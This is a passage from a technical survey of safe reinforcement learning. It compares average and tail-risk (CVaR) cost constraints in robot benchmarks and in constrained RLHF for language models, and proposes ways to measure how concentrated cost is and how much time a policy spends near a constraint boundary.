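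This would explain the loss of return better than it explains the remaining cost, since a robot that stays still in a safe place incurs no cost. In step-by-step records of OQ-SAC policies, violations in the highest-cost navigation episodes accumulated over long stretches, not in a quick crossing of one hazard. This could happen if a robot that no longer pursues its goal drifts into a hazard zone and stays there.

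### Better results in locomotion

The same study produced very different results on four speed-limited locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body runs or walks. Tetteh and Fleming trained three to five policies per method and task, and counted a method as safe only if every one of them was tail-safe. The table gives average return, followed by CVaR:

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
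|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868; 0 | 3,255; 597 | 3,146; 581 |
| Hopper | 877; 1.0 | 1,164; 97 | 517; 18 |
| Ant | 2,656; 0.9 | 2,909; 6.1 | 171; 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617; 10.7 | 1,273; 6.8 | 551; 54 |

OQ-SAC was safe on the first three tasks but narrowly unsafe on Walker2d, where one of its five policies had a CVaR of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian was safe on Ant and Walker2d. PPO-Lagrangian had at least one unsafe policy on every task, including the two where its average CVaR was below 25.

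On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC's return was about a tenth lower than that of the unsafe methods, and its cost was zero. A representative SAC-Lagrangian policy exceeded ten times the cost budget in 85 of 200 episodes, so the unsafe policies there are not examples of rare violations.

OQ-SAC penalises the upper tail of predicted cost and, during training, tries actions that might turn out better than its critics predict. Neither feature was necessary on its own. A version that penalised mean cost was also safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and on Hopper it earned a return of 1,246 instead of 877. The simpler method of training SAC-Lagrangian with a budget below 25 also worked. Single runs with budgets of 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper produced tail-safe policies with returns of 1,693 and 1,000. These budgets did not guarantee tail safety, because only a mean cost of 2.5 or less ensures a CVaR of at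 most 25 at α = 0.1.

The multiplier may matter more than either feature. OQ-SAC uses a fixed multiplier for each task, between 20 and 30 for locomotion. Tetteh and Fleming chose a fixed multiplier after an adaptive one proved unstable on Ant, where one run reached a return of 2,715 during training but its final policy had a return of −628.

They explain the contrast between task types by proposing that a policy can limit its tail risk when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. They ran OQ-SAC policies for 200 episodes on four tasks. On HalfCheetah, every episode was within budget, and the median return was 2,931. On Walker2d, 99.5% of episodes were within budget, and the median return was 2,962. On PointGoal2, safe episodes had almost no return, and on PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in return. These results fit the tasks, since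 a running robot can usually obey a speed limit by slowing down a little, whereas a hazard may block the way to a goal.

However, the explanation is partly circular. A policy that stays within budget in every episode is tail-safe by definition, so the frequency of safe episodes largely restates the result. Explaining the result would require evidence about which policies are possible in each task. Yang and colleagues' results, from a method whose dual policy deliberately collects violations, suggest that safe navigation is at least sometimes possible. On a goal-reaching task, their method kept a high return with a mean cost of 0.09, so the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes can be no more than 0.9. The two studies probably differ in their task settings or training, because Yang and colleagues' policies also earned high returns on a pushing task, while none of Tetteh and Fleming's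 earned more than 0.6 on PointPush1. Even so, Tetteh and Fleming's tasks may have allowed safe policies that the methods failed to find.

In Tetteh and Fleming's data, at least one method controlled the tail in each locomotion task, but none did in any navigation task. Any difference between the two groups of tasks, including how the cost is defined, could therefore explain the result. Most averages are based on three training runs, and each CVaR is based on ten episodes per run. The policies received compact numerical observations, so the experiments do not show what would happen with camera images.

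### Did the costly episodes earn reward?

In the two clearest cases where a policy met the mean limit but failed the tail limit, the policy earned almost no return. CPO's return on PointGoal1 was 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best methods, and OQ-SAC's return on PointPush1 was −0.1. These cases show that an average within the limit can hide very high costs in the tail, but not that a policy gains return from those costs, which exploitation requires. The two policies look more like the warehouse robot that slides on a wet floor than the one that squeezes past the workers.

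The policies that earned high returns on PointGoal1 had mean costs of about twice the budget. To demonstrate exploitation, an experiment would need a policy that meets the mean limit, exceeds the tail limit and earns more by risking high costs than by avoiding them.

One further experiment comes close to the first two conditions. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, training one OQ-SAC policy for each. The return in costly episodes follows from their other figures, with some rounding error:

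| Hazards | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes | Return in costly episodes | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 28.0 | about 27 | 40.9 |
| 2 | 94% | −0.4 | near 0 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 62% | 27.4 | about 27 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 34% | 27.7 | about 26 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 63% | 4.9 | about 10 | 397.2 |

With a single hazard, the policy earned a high return but failed the tail limit. It would meet the mean limit unless the 90 episodes within budget had an average cost above 23. Its high-cost episodes earned slightly less than the others, so there is no sign that the extra cost led to extra reward, but as in the blocked-aisle example, this comparison can't rule out exploitation.

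The policy with two hazards earned no reward and stayed within budget in 94% of episodes. For its CVaR to be 116, the other six episodes must have cost at least 177 each on average. With 16 hazards, costly episodes earned about twice as much reward as safe ones, as one would expect if taking risks increased reward. But this policy's CVaR of 397 implies a mean cost of at least 39.7, so it also exceeded the mean limit.

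### Safety compensation in language models

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the language model towards responses with high predicted reward. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a cost model that scores how harmful a response is. The method maximises expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost, which it enforces with a Lagrange multiplier. Each episode here is one prompt and one response.

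These costs can be negative, unlike those in the robot tasks. A response counts as safe if its cost is zero or less, and the limit on the mean is usually zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of two responses with costs of −10 and 5. Their mean is −2.5, so the model satisfies the constraint even though the second response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation.

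Negative costs remove the protection that Markov's inequality gave in the robot tasks. If a share p of responses cost a each and the rest cost −b each, the mean is at most zero whenever

$$p \le \frac{b}{a+b} .$$

With a = 5 and b = 10, two thirds of responses could be unsafe. If costs could not be negative, a limit of zero on the mean would permit no unsafe responses.

Very negative costs also overstate how much safety they add. In the cost model that Peng and colleagues describe, a response with cost C has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−C)) of being unsafe:

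| Cost | Probability that the response is unsafe |
|---|---|
| −10 | 0.005% |
| −5 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

Lowering one response's cost from −5 to −10 reduces its probability of being unsafe by less than one percentage point. When costs are averaged, however, the lower cost offsets an increase from 0 to 5 that makes another response almost certainly unsafe.

Their alternative, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging, so safe responses count as zero and cannot offset unsafe ones. In the two-response example, the mean becomes 2.5 instead of −2.5, so the penalty weight rises where the multiplier in Safe RLHF would fall. RePO sorts each training batch into safe and unsafe responses, then trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone and applies the cost penalty only to the unsafe ones. The penalty weight never decreases, but it has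 an upper limit, so in practice RePO does not guarantee that every response will be safe.

Peng and colleagues trained two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. They measured mean cost and safety on one set of test prompts using the same cost model as in training, then asked GPT-4o, a larger language model, to judge safety on a different and mostly separate set:

| Model and training | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
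|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF stayed well within its limit on both models, but the cost model rated 9% of the Alpaca responses and 23% of the Llama responses as unsafe. Safety compensation can therefore affect much more of the distribution than the worst few percent.

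Peng and colleagues also studied training on selected sets of prompts. When the starting model's mean cost was already below the limit, nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and training under the average constraint did not improve safety further. Near the end of fine-tuning, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO. These batches came from the selected prompts, so the results are consistent with the lower rates on the test set.

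This is an early result, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the constraint. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues compared RePO with a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already trained and released. For Llama 3.2-3B, they trained both models themselves but used a learning rate two and a half times as high for RePO. However, GPT-4o's judgements make it unlikely that RePO merely learned to satisfy one cost model.

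### Later work on average constraints

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats a limit on expected harmfulness as the standard objective for constrained RLHF. Some follow-up methods enforce that limit more reliably but still let low-harm responses offset harmful ones in the average.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that releases a model only if it passes a statistical test on held-out prompts. The model passes if an upper confidence bound on its mean cost is below the limit. Suppose half of 1,000 test responses have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of 5. Their mean is −2.5, their standard deviation is 7.5, and the 95% upper bound is about −2.1. With a limit of zero, the model passes even though half of its responses are unsafe, because the test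 bounds only the mean.

Their cost model also learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt would leave these comparisons unchanged, so the data do not determine whether a score of −10 on one prompt is equivalent to −10 on another, although averaging across prompts assumes that it is.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) penalise max(𝔼[C] − d, 0). They average the costs and then rectify the result, whereas RePO rectifies before averaging. For costs of −10 and 5 with a limit of zero, their penalty is zero and RePO's is positive. They acknowledge that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)" and argue that a limit on every possible response would make training brittle.

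However, their cost model reduces compensation because it outputs a probability of harm between 0 and 1, so a safe response can't have a negative cost. If the limit on the mean were 0.05, at most 10% of responses could have a probability of harm of 0.5 or more. Pandit and colleagues also report that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words. It gave an unsafe rating to a reply telling a novelist that a character could not realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. Some responses that Peng and colleagues counted as unsafe may therefore have been harmless.

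Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about the tail in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. Their method compares a model's whole cost distribution with that of a reference model, and can give extra weight to the most harmful responses. The reference model, Qwen2.5-3B after basic instruction training, had a mean cost of about zero, but only 55% of its responses were safe. A limit of zero on the mean would have accepted it almost unchanged. For a fair comparison, they trained Safe RLHF with a limit of −10, which raised the safe share to 93%. Their own method with CVaR weighting reached 97%.

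That version had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF but a less harmful tail, so ranking the two by mean cost would favour the model with the worse tail. The improvement came with some loss of helpfulness. The version that weighted all parts of the distribution equally reached only 92%, and its three training runs varied widely, so the extra weight on the tail seems to have mattered more than using the whole distribution. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, a separate language model preferred the CVaR version in 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 25%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

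Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, show how little an average can reveal about the tail. They trained versions of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to do well on the worst fraction α of responses, then scored each on its worst fifth and its worst four fifths. The scores are negated costs, so higher is safer:

| α used in training | Score on the worst 20% | Score on the worst 80% |
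|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| 0.3 | 7.01 | 9.12 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| 0.7 | 5.47 | 9.16 |
| 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |

The first four models are almost identical on the broad measure but differ by up to three points on the worst fifth. Even the lowest of these scores corresponds to a cost of about −5.5, on the safe side of zero, so the table doesn't show that any of the models often produced unsafe responses. The safety task did not score helpfulness, so it can't show whether improving the tail made responses less useful. The training objective measures the tail separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts, so good results on most prompts can still offset bad results on a few.

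None of these studies directly tests whether language models earn reward from their remaining unsafe responses, but Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues report relevant figures. They compared the reward of each Safe RLHF response with that of the reference model's response to the same prompt. Safe RLHF's responses were safe 96% of the time when they earned the higher reward, but only 61% of the time when they earned less. The lower-reward group contains about 9% of prompts but roughly half of the unsafe responses. At least in that half, the harmful response was also less helpful than the reference model's, which points to imperfect training more than to use of the budget to gain reward. The other half could include some exploitation, since those responses earned more than the reference model's, but a safe response to the same prompts might have earned more still.

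## Measuring how concentrated the cost is

The robot experiments compared mean cost with CVaR, but neither figure alone shows tail concentration, the share of the cost that comes from a few episodes. Safe reinforcement learning appears to have no standard definition of tail concentration, and researchers who look beyond the mean use several other measures. Chemingui and colleagues report the fraction of episodes within budget. This is 90% for the 90/10 policy, and would still be 90% if its bad episodes cost 1,000 each. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the expected excess cost, which is the mean of max(C − d, 0). With a budget of d = 25, this is 0.1 × 75 = 7.5 for the 90/10 policy, but it is also 7.5 for a policy that costs 775 in one episode out of 100 and nothing in the rest.

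*CSPO* (2026) counts the training epochs in which the average episode cost exceeds the limit. With 20 episodes per epoch, the 90/10 policy exceeds it in about 1% of epochs, although 10% of its episodes are over budget. *Higher-order Gini indices* (2025) uses the term "tail concentration" differently, for a property of inequality measures that compare several random draws at a time. The two definitions below are therefore working definitions, adapted from economics and insurance.

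### Concentration by episode

By episode, tail concentration is the share of total cost that falls in the worst fraction α of episodes:

$$T_\alpha = \frac{\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)}{\mathbb{E}[C]} .$$

With 100 test episodes and α = 0.1, the measure is the sum of the ten largest costs divided by the sum of all 100. *Pareto models for risk management* (Charpentier and Flachaire, 2019) applies the same measure to insurance losses and calls it the top share. Economists use it to state how much of a country's wealth the richest 1% own.

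If every episode costs the same, T_α equals α. The earlier bound on CVaR means that T_α can't exceed 1, so the ratio of tail cost to mean cost has a ceiling:

$$\frac{\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)}{\mathbb{E}[C]} = \frac{T_\alpha}{\alpha} \le \frac{1}{\alpha} .$$

At α = 0.1, the ratio therefore lies between 1 and 10. A policy reaches 10 only if all its cost falls in the worst tenth of its episodes. This upper limit doesn't apply when costs can be negative, as some language model costs can. For two responses with costs of −10 and 5, the formula gives a meaningless share of −100% at α = 0.5. Replacing each cost with max(C, 0) first, as RePO does, restores the limit.

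Tetteh and Fleming print this ratio for two of their methods on all eight tasks. Multiplying it by 0.1 gives the tail concentration. These are the results for navigation:

| Task | Method | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Ratio | Share of cost in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | OQ-SAC | 58 | 358 | 6.2 | 62% |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 55 | 475 | 8.6 | 86% |
| PointButton1 | OQ-SAC | 99 | 397 | 4.0 | 40% |
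| PointButton1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 45 | 245 | 5.4 | 54% |
| CarButton1 | OQ-SAC | 88 | 468 | 5.3 | 53% |
| CarButton1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 49 | 331 | 6.8 | 68% |
| PointPush1 | OQ-SAC | 20 | 204 | 10.2 | nearly 100% |
| PointPush1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 8 | 76 | 9.5 | 95% |

The ratio of 10.2 is above the ceiling of 10, so it must come from rounded inputs. A mean printed as 20 could be as high as 20.5, and a CVaR printed as 204 could be as low as 203.5. The true ratio is therefore between 9.9 and 10, which means at least 99% of the cost lies in the worst tenth of episodes. Rounding matters more when the mean is small, as with SAC-Lagrangian on the same task, whose share could be from 89% to 100%.

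By the same calculation, CPO's cost on PointGoal1 is more concentrated than that of the other methods. Its mean of 19 and CVaR of 139 give a share of about 73%, compared with 24% for SAC-Lagrangian, whose mean cost is more than twice as high. These figures are all averages over training runs, so each share describes the cost in the ten worst episodes of each run.

### Why the share needs a cost level beside it

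T_α does not measure how much harm a policy does, because doubling the cost of every episode leaves it unchanged. OQ-SAC on the Hopper task has a reported ratio of 10, the maximum possible, but the policy is tail-safe, with a mean cost of 0.1 and a CVaR of 1, far below the budget of 25. SAC-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah has a ratio of only 1.9, meaning that its worst tenth of episodes account for 19% of the cost, but its mean cost is 308, more than twelve times the budget.

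When the mean cost is very low, the worst tenth of episodes will almost inevitably hold a high share of the total. In the speed-limited tasks, each episode's cost is a whole number, so a policy with a mean cost of 0.1 can have violations in at most a tenth of its episodes. The worst tenth then holds all of the cost, whatever causes the violations. Removing a policy's routine violations makes it safer but also concentrates its cost, because the few violations that remain make up more of the total.

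The share is most useful for comparing policies with equal mean cost, because at a fixed α the policy with the higher share then also has the higher CVaR. On PointGoal2 the two methods have similar means, 58 and 55. SAC-Lagrangian has both the higher share and the higher CVaR, but its CVaR varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 111) that three runs are too few to confirm the difference. On PointButton1 the means differ by a factor of two. SAC-Lagrangian has the higher share but the lower CVaR, so ranking by share would favour the other method despite its higher CVaR.

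### How the choice of α can hide a tail

Suppose a policy costs 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000 and nothing in the others. Its mean cost is 1, and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.001 × 1,000 / 0.1 = 10. It passes both the average constraint and the tail-safety test that Tetteh and Fleming use, with a disaster at forty times the budget. The worst tenth of its episodes consists of one disaster for every 99 harmless runs. Comparing it with the 90/10 policy at several levels shows the difference:

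| α | CVaR, one disaster in 1,000 | CVaR, 90/10 policy | Share, one disaster in 1,000 | Share, 90/10 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 1% |

At α = 0.1, both policies have a share of 100%, and the one with the rare disaster looks ten times safer by CVaR. Their CVaRs are equal at α = 0.01, and CVaR doesn't show the disaster's full cost until α falls to 0.001. The share stays at 100% down to the smallest α that still covers all the costly episodes, then falls. That α is 0.1 for the 90/10 policy and 0.001 for the other, so it roughly estimates how rare the costly episodes are.

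Two policies with the same mean and CVaR can still differ within the tail. If nine of the 90/10 policy's bad episodes cost 50 and the tenth costs 550, its mean is still 10, its CVaR at α = 0.1 is still 100 and its share is still 100%. The change appears only at a smaller α. *An optimal three-way stable and monotonic spectrum of bounds on quantiles* (2013) shows the same weakness in CVaR with two portfolios of equal expected loss, and proposes a family of measures that respond to such differences at every level.

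A single summary of the whole distribution doesn't remove the need to choose levels. Economists often use the Gini index, which *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes* (2016) writes for a risk as

$$G = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|C_1 - C_2|}{2\,\mathbb{E}[C]} ,$$

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of two independent episodes. It is 0 when all episodes cost the same and 0.9 for the 90/10 policy. But suppose one policy costs 20 in half its episodes and 0 in the other half, while another has 51% of its cost in 1% of its episodes and spreads the rest evenly. Both have a Gini index of 0.5, although the worst hundredth holds 2% of the cost in one case and 51% in the other. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, train policies to reduce the Gini deviation, a related quantity, as a replacement for variance. It suits that purpose, since variance is sensitive to the numerical scale of the rewards,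 but it measures general spread more than the far tail.

### Concentration by state

Concentration by episode shows that a few runs have high cost, but not where in the task the cost arises. To find where, an evaluator divides the states into cells, such as areas of a floor plan combined with ranges of speed, and calculates each cell's share of all visits and of all cost. The evaluator then ranks the cells by cost per visit and plots the cumulative share of cost against the cumulative share of visits.

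This is a form of Lorenz curve, which the insurance statistics textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) introduces as a graph of income against population. If every visit has the same cost, the curve is a straight diagonal line. An income curve usually starts with the poorest people, but this one starts with the costliest cells, so it rises steeply at first if the cost is concentrated. The closest precedent is the ordered Lorenz curve in *Predictive Claim Scores for Dynamic Multi-Product Risk Classification in Insurance* (2019), which compares the share of losses with the share of premiums. The curve here uses visits instead of premiums.

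The earlier example with a common, an occasional and a rarest state shows what the curve can reveal. Three policies had the same mean cost of 1 but took the risk in different states:

| Policy | Share of cost in costliest 1% of visits | Share of cost in costliest 10% of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Risk only in the rarest state | 100% | 100% |
| Risk equally often in all states | 27% | 51% |
| No risk in the rarest state | 10% | 90% |

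Cost can be concentrated by state but not by episode, or the reverse. A robot that crosses the same hazard zone for 10 steps in every 1,000-step episode has all its cost in 1% of its visits, but the worst tenth of its episodes holds only 10% of the cost. Conversely, a policy might choose at random at the start of each episode, with probability 2.5%, to take a risk on all 1,000 steps. The worst tenth of its episodes then holds all the cost, while its cost per visit is the same in every state. Cost that is much more concentrated by episode than by state suggests that something the chosen cells don't capture separates good episodes from bad ones, such as a random choice by the policy or a hazard that the cells don't distinguish.

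Cells that are too small make the cost look concentrated by chance. Suppose a policy visits 1,000 cells ten times each and has a 1% chance of a violation on every visit. About 96 cells will record a violation, so fewer than 10% of the cells will appear to contain all of the cost. Ranking the cells using half of the episodes and measuring their cost in the other half removes this effect. The highest-ranked tenth of the cells would then hold about 10% of the cost.

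Cost is also recorded where the harm occurs, which may be after the decision that led to it. The warehouse robot commits to the side passage at the blocked aisle, but the cost accrues in the passage. Grouping episodes by their starting conditions avoids this problem. Episodes with a blocked aisle make up 10% of the total and account for all of the cost.

### A measurement procedure

The following steps apply both definitions to a trained policy:

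1. Run the final policy on many new episodes. Record the starting conditions and total cost of each one, along with the state and cost at each step. In a simulator, record the true state instead of the policy's representation of it. If the cost only counts violations, record their severity too.
2. Before looking at the results, choose several levels of α and the boundaries of the state cells. Choosing them afterwards makes it easy to find a level at which a policy passes, or a cell in which it looks dangerous. The smallest α should reflect how rare a disaster would have to be before the designers could accept it.
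3. Calculate the mean cost, then CVaR and T_α at each level. Plot the curve by state, ranking the cells on one half of the episodes and measuring cost on the other.
4. Estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. Draw the same number of episodes at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate every figure. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate confidence interval. The draws should consist of whole episodes, because steps within an episode are not independent.
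5. Repeat the measurements on a reference policy with the same mean cost, using the same starting conditions.

The reference matters because some concentration is normal. If a policy has an independent 2% chance of a violation on each of 1,000 steps, its mean cost is 20, and chance alone puts about 14% of the total cost in the worst tenth of episodes. This calculation can serve as a reference when no suitable policy is available. OQ-SAC on PointPush1 had the same mean cost, but its worst tenth of episodes accounted for at least 99% of the total, so chance variation between steps can't explain its tail. A trained reference policy is better because it also runs on the task's easy and hard layouts, which concentrate the cost of almost any policy.

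Getting policies with equal mean cost usually requires training with several budgets and choosing the closest result. Switching between a safe and a risky policy at the start of each episode would also produce the right mean, but it would make the cost more concentrated. Tetteh and Fleming reset test episode i with the same random seed for every policy, so methods on the same task face the same 100 layouts. The bootstrap can then draw the same layouts for both policies, which removes some of the noise from the comparison.

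### The error when ten episodes make up the tail

For large samples, the standard error of an estimated CVaR is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2 + (1-\alpha)\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^2}{\alpha n}} ,$$

where n is the number of episodes and s is the standard deviation of cost within the tail. Suppose VaR is 50, CVaR is 150 and s is 100. The standard error is then about 44 with 100 episodes and 14 with 1,000. Errors of this size don't threaten the finding that a CVaR of 475 exceeds a budget of 25. They matter in close cases, such as the Walker2d policy that failed with a CVaR of 28.3 and might have passed on a different set of 100 episodes. Moghimi and Ávila Pires used 1,000 episodes per training run for some of their results, which puts 100 episodes in the same tail.

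The estimate also tends to be too low. In 100 episodes of the 90/10 policy, the number of bad ones varies around ten. If there are seven, the estimated CVaR is 70, but if there are 13, it is still only 100, because the ten worst all cost 100. The average estimate is about 88, and roughly one test in five gives 70 or less. The estimated share is also biased downward, averaging 91% when the true value is 100%. Averaging the results of many 100-episode tests would not help, since the average would settle at about 88.

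Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, show how large this bias can become when extreme values are common. They simulated a distribution in which the top 1% truly holds 65.8% of the total:

| Sample size | Average estimated share of the top 1% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.5% |
| 100,000 | 53.9% |
| 100,000,000 | 60.7% |

They also prove that averaging the estimated shares from separate parts of a sample gives a lower expected value than pooling the data, so test episodes from the same policy should go into one calculation. Their simulation overstates the bias for most robot tasks because it uses a heavy-tailed distribution with no finite variance, whereas an episode of 1,000 steps has a maximum cost. The bias remains in small samples, where it makes a policy's cost look less concentrated than it is.

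A bootstrap can't fix either problem completely, because it only reuses costs recorded in the test. If a disaster happens in one episode out of 1,000, about 90% of 100-episode tests contain none. Every cost is then zero, the bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero, and the share is undefined. An interval for one policy also doesn't cover differences between training runs, which can be larger. The CVaR of 204 on PointPush1, for example, is the average of three runs with a standard deviation of 139.

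### What extreme value theory adds

At α = 0.01, a test of 100 episodes leaves a single episode in the tail. Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate the tail from a larger number of moderately bad episodes. Its central result here, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, concerns the amount by which a random quantity exceeds a threshold u. For most common distributions, as the threshold rises, this excess approaches a generalised Pareto distribution:

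$$P(C - u \le x \mid C > u) \approx 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi} .$$

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the tail dies away. A positive ξ means a heavy tail with no upper limit, zero means an exponential one, and a negative ξ means that cost has a maximum. After fitting both numbers to the observed excesses, one can calculate CVaR beyond the range of the data. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) gives the formula, which holds for ξ below 1:

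$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha + \frac{\sigma + \xi\,(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha - u)}{1 - \xi} .$$

Suppose 20 of 100 test episodes cost more than u = 25, and the fit gives σ = 40 and ξ = 0.2. The estimated CVaR at α = 0.01 is 280. This estimate uses 20 episodes instead of one, but it depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape ξ | VaR at α = 0.01 | CVaR at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 185 |
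| 0.2 | 189 | 280 |
| 0.4 | 256 | 477 |

With 20 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.27, so all of these rows are consistent with the data. A full refit would also change σ, which would narrow the range somewhat. Extrapolating further can give impossible costs. With ξ = 0.4, one episode in 10,000 would exceed a cost of about 2,000, which is twice the maximum in the speed-limited tasks.

*Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) explains that a high threshold leaves few data and a noisy estimate, whereas a low one biases the estimate by including costs too small for the theorem to apply. It derives a correction for this bias, which allows a lower threshold and so more data. Charpentier and Flachaire warn that real losses may follow a strict Pareto law only above the 99.9% quantile. The generalised form is more flexible, but if it needed a threshold that high,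 collecting even ten costs above it would take about 10,000 episodes.

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory during training. Its method, EVO, fits a generalised Pareto distribution to episodes whose cost exceeds the mean, and requires the mean plus a chosen quantile of the excess to stay within the budget. Costly episodes become scarce as the policy improves, so EVO adds reweighted data from earlier policies to the fit and trains more often on extreme samples.

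Gao and colleagues prove that their quantile estimate has a lower variance than ordinary quantile regression. If half of all episodes exceed the mean, their formula puts the variance of the 90% quantile estimate at 44% of the regression variance. But this assumes that both methods use the same number of samples. In a single batch, only half of the episodes exceed the threshold, which raises the figure to 89% even if the threshold is known exactly. Most of the gain in this case must therefore come from the older data that their method adds. Their experiments support this explanation, since the fitted distribution became more variable when they removed that data.

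In tests by Gao and colleagues, EVO kept cost within a budget of 25 on one navigation task with as few as 10 samples for the fit. On another, it did so consistently once it had more than 20. The fitted distribution matched training costs better than a Gaussian did, but it fitted poorly when extreme costs were close to ordinary ones. The researchers attribute this to a threshold that was too low. They describe the results as zero constraint violations, but their graphs plot average cost and so do not show how many episodes exceeded the budget.

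Chemingui and colleagues later ran EVO themselves and counted episodes. In the last fifth of training, these were the results for EVO and CPO:

| Task | Method | Episodes within budget | Average return of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | EVO | 98.8% | 3.68 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 25.8% | 19.21 |
| PointCircle1 | EVO | 99.0% | 44.27 |
| PointCircle1 | CPO | 77.5% | 47.16 |

So EVO made costly episodes rare on both tasks, but it lost a little return on PointCircle1 and a very large amount on PointGoal1. Counting the episodes over budget doesn't measure how costly they were. If the 1.2% of episodes over budget on PointGoal1 cost 1,000 each, CVaR at α = 0.1 would be at least 120.

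Chemingui and colleagues argue that fitting a distribution to the tail during training is fragile because the policy keeps changing, the data are correlated, and costs pile up at particular values such as zero. When testing a finished policy, the policy no longer changes and independent test episodes remove the correlation, but costs can still pile up. For example, the 90/10 policy's excesses over a threshold of 25 all equal 75, so no smooth distribution describes them well. A histogram of the excesses would show this before anyone relied on the fit.

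## Measuring time spent near the constraint boundary

Tail concentration describes costs that a test has recorded. A policy may also run for long periods just inside a limit, where it incurs no cost but a small disturbance would carry it across. Boundary time measures this behaviour. It requires a margin m_t, the distance at step t between the constrained quantity and its limit. For a robot with speed v_t and a speed limit v_max, the margin is v_max − v_t, which is negative when the robot is speeding. For a chosen width ε, boundary time is

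$$B(\varepsilon) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{0 < m_t < \varepsilon\}\right]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} ,$$

where T is the number of steps in an episode and the indicator **1** equals one when its condition holds and zero otherwise. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps and the robot spends an average of 200 of them within ε of the limit, boundary time is 20%.

This is a working definition because safe reinforcement learning appears to have no standard one, but researchers use similar quantities. In a simulated highway-merging task, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* bases its cost on the distance to the nearest vehicle, because collisions are rare in short simulations and near-collisions are common. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, report the share of time a simulated ship spends within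 555 metres of another vessel. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, measure how many of a controller's actions lie within 5% of the smallest or largest value an actuator accepts. These actions break no safety limit, but they leave the controller little room to push harder in the same direction.

### State limits and the cost budget

A state boundary is a limit on some quantity at each step, such as a speed limit. The budget boundary is the point at which a policy's mean cost equals the budget d. A policy can be close to one boundary and far from the other. Suppose each step of speeding costs 1 and the budget is 25 per episode. A robot that always runs just under the speed limit spends nearly all its time near the state boundary, but its mean cost is zero. If a robot instead runs slowly in 39 of every 40 episodes and speeds on all 1,000 steps of the remaining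 one, its mean cost is exactly 25, though it spends almost no time near the state boundary.

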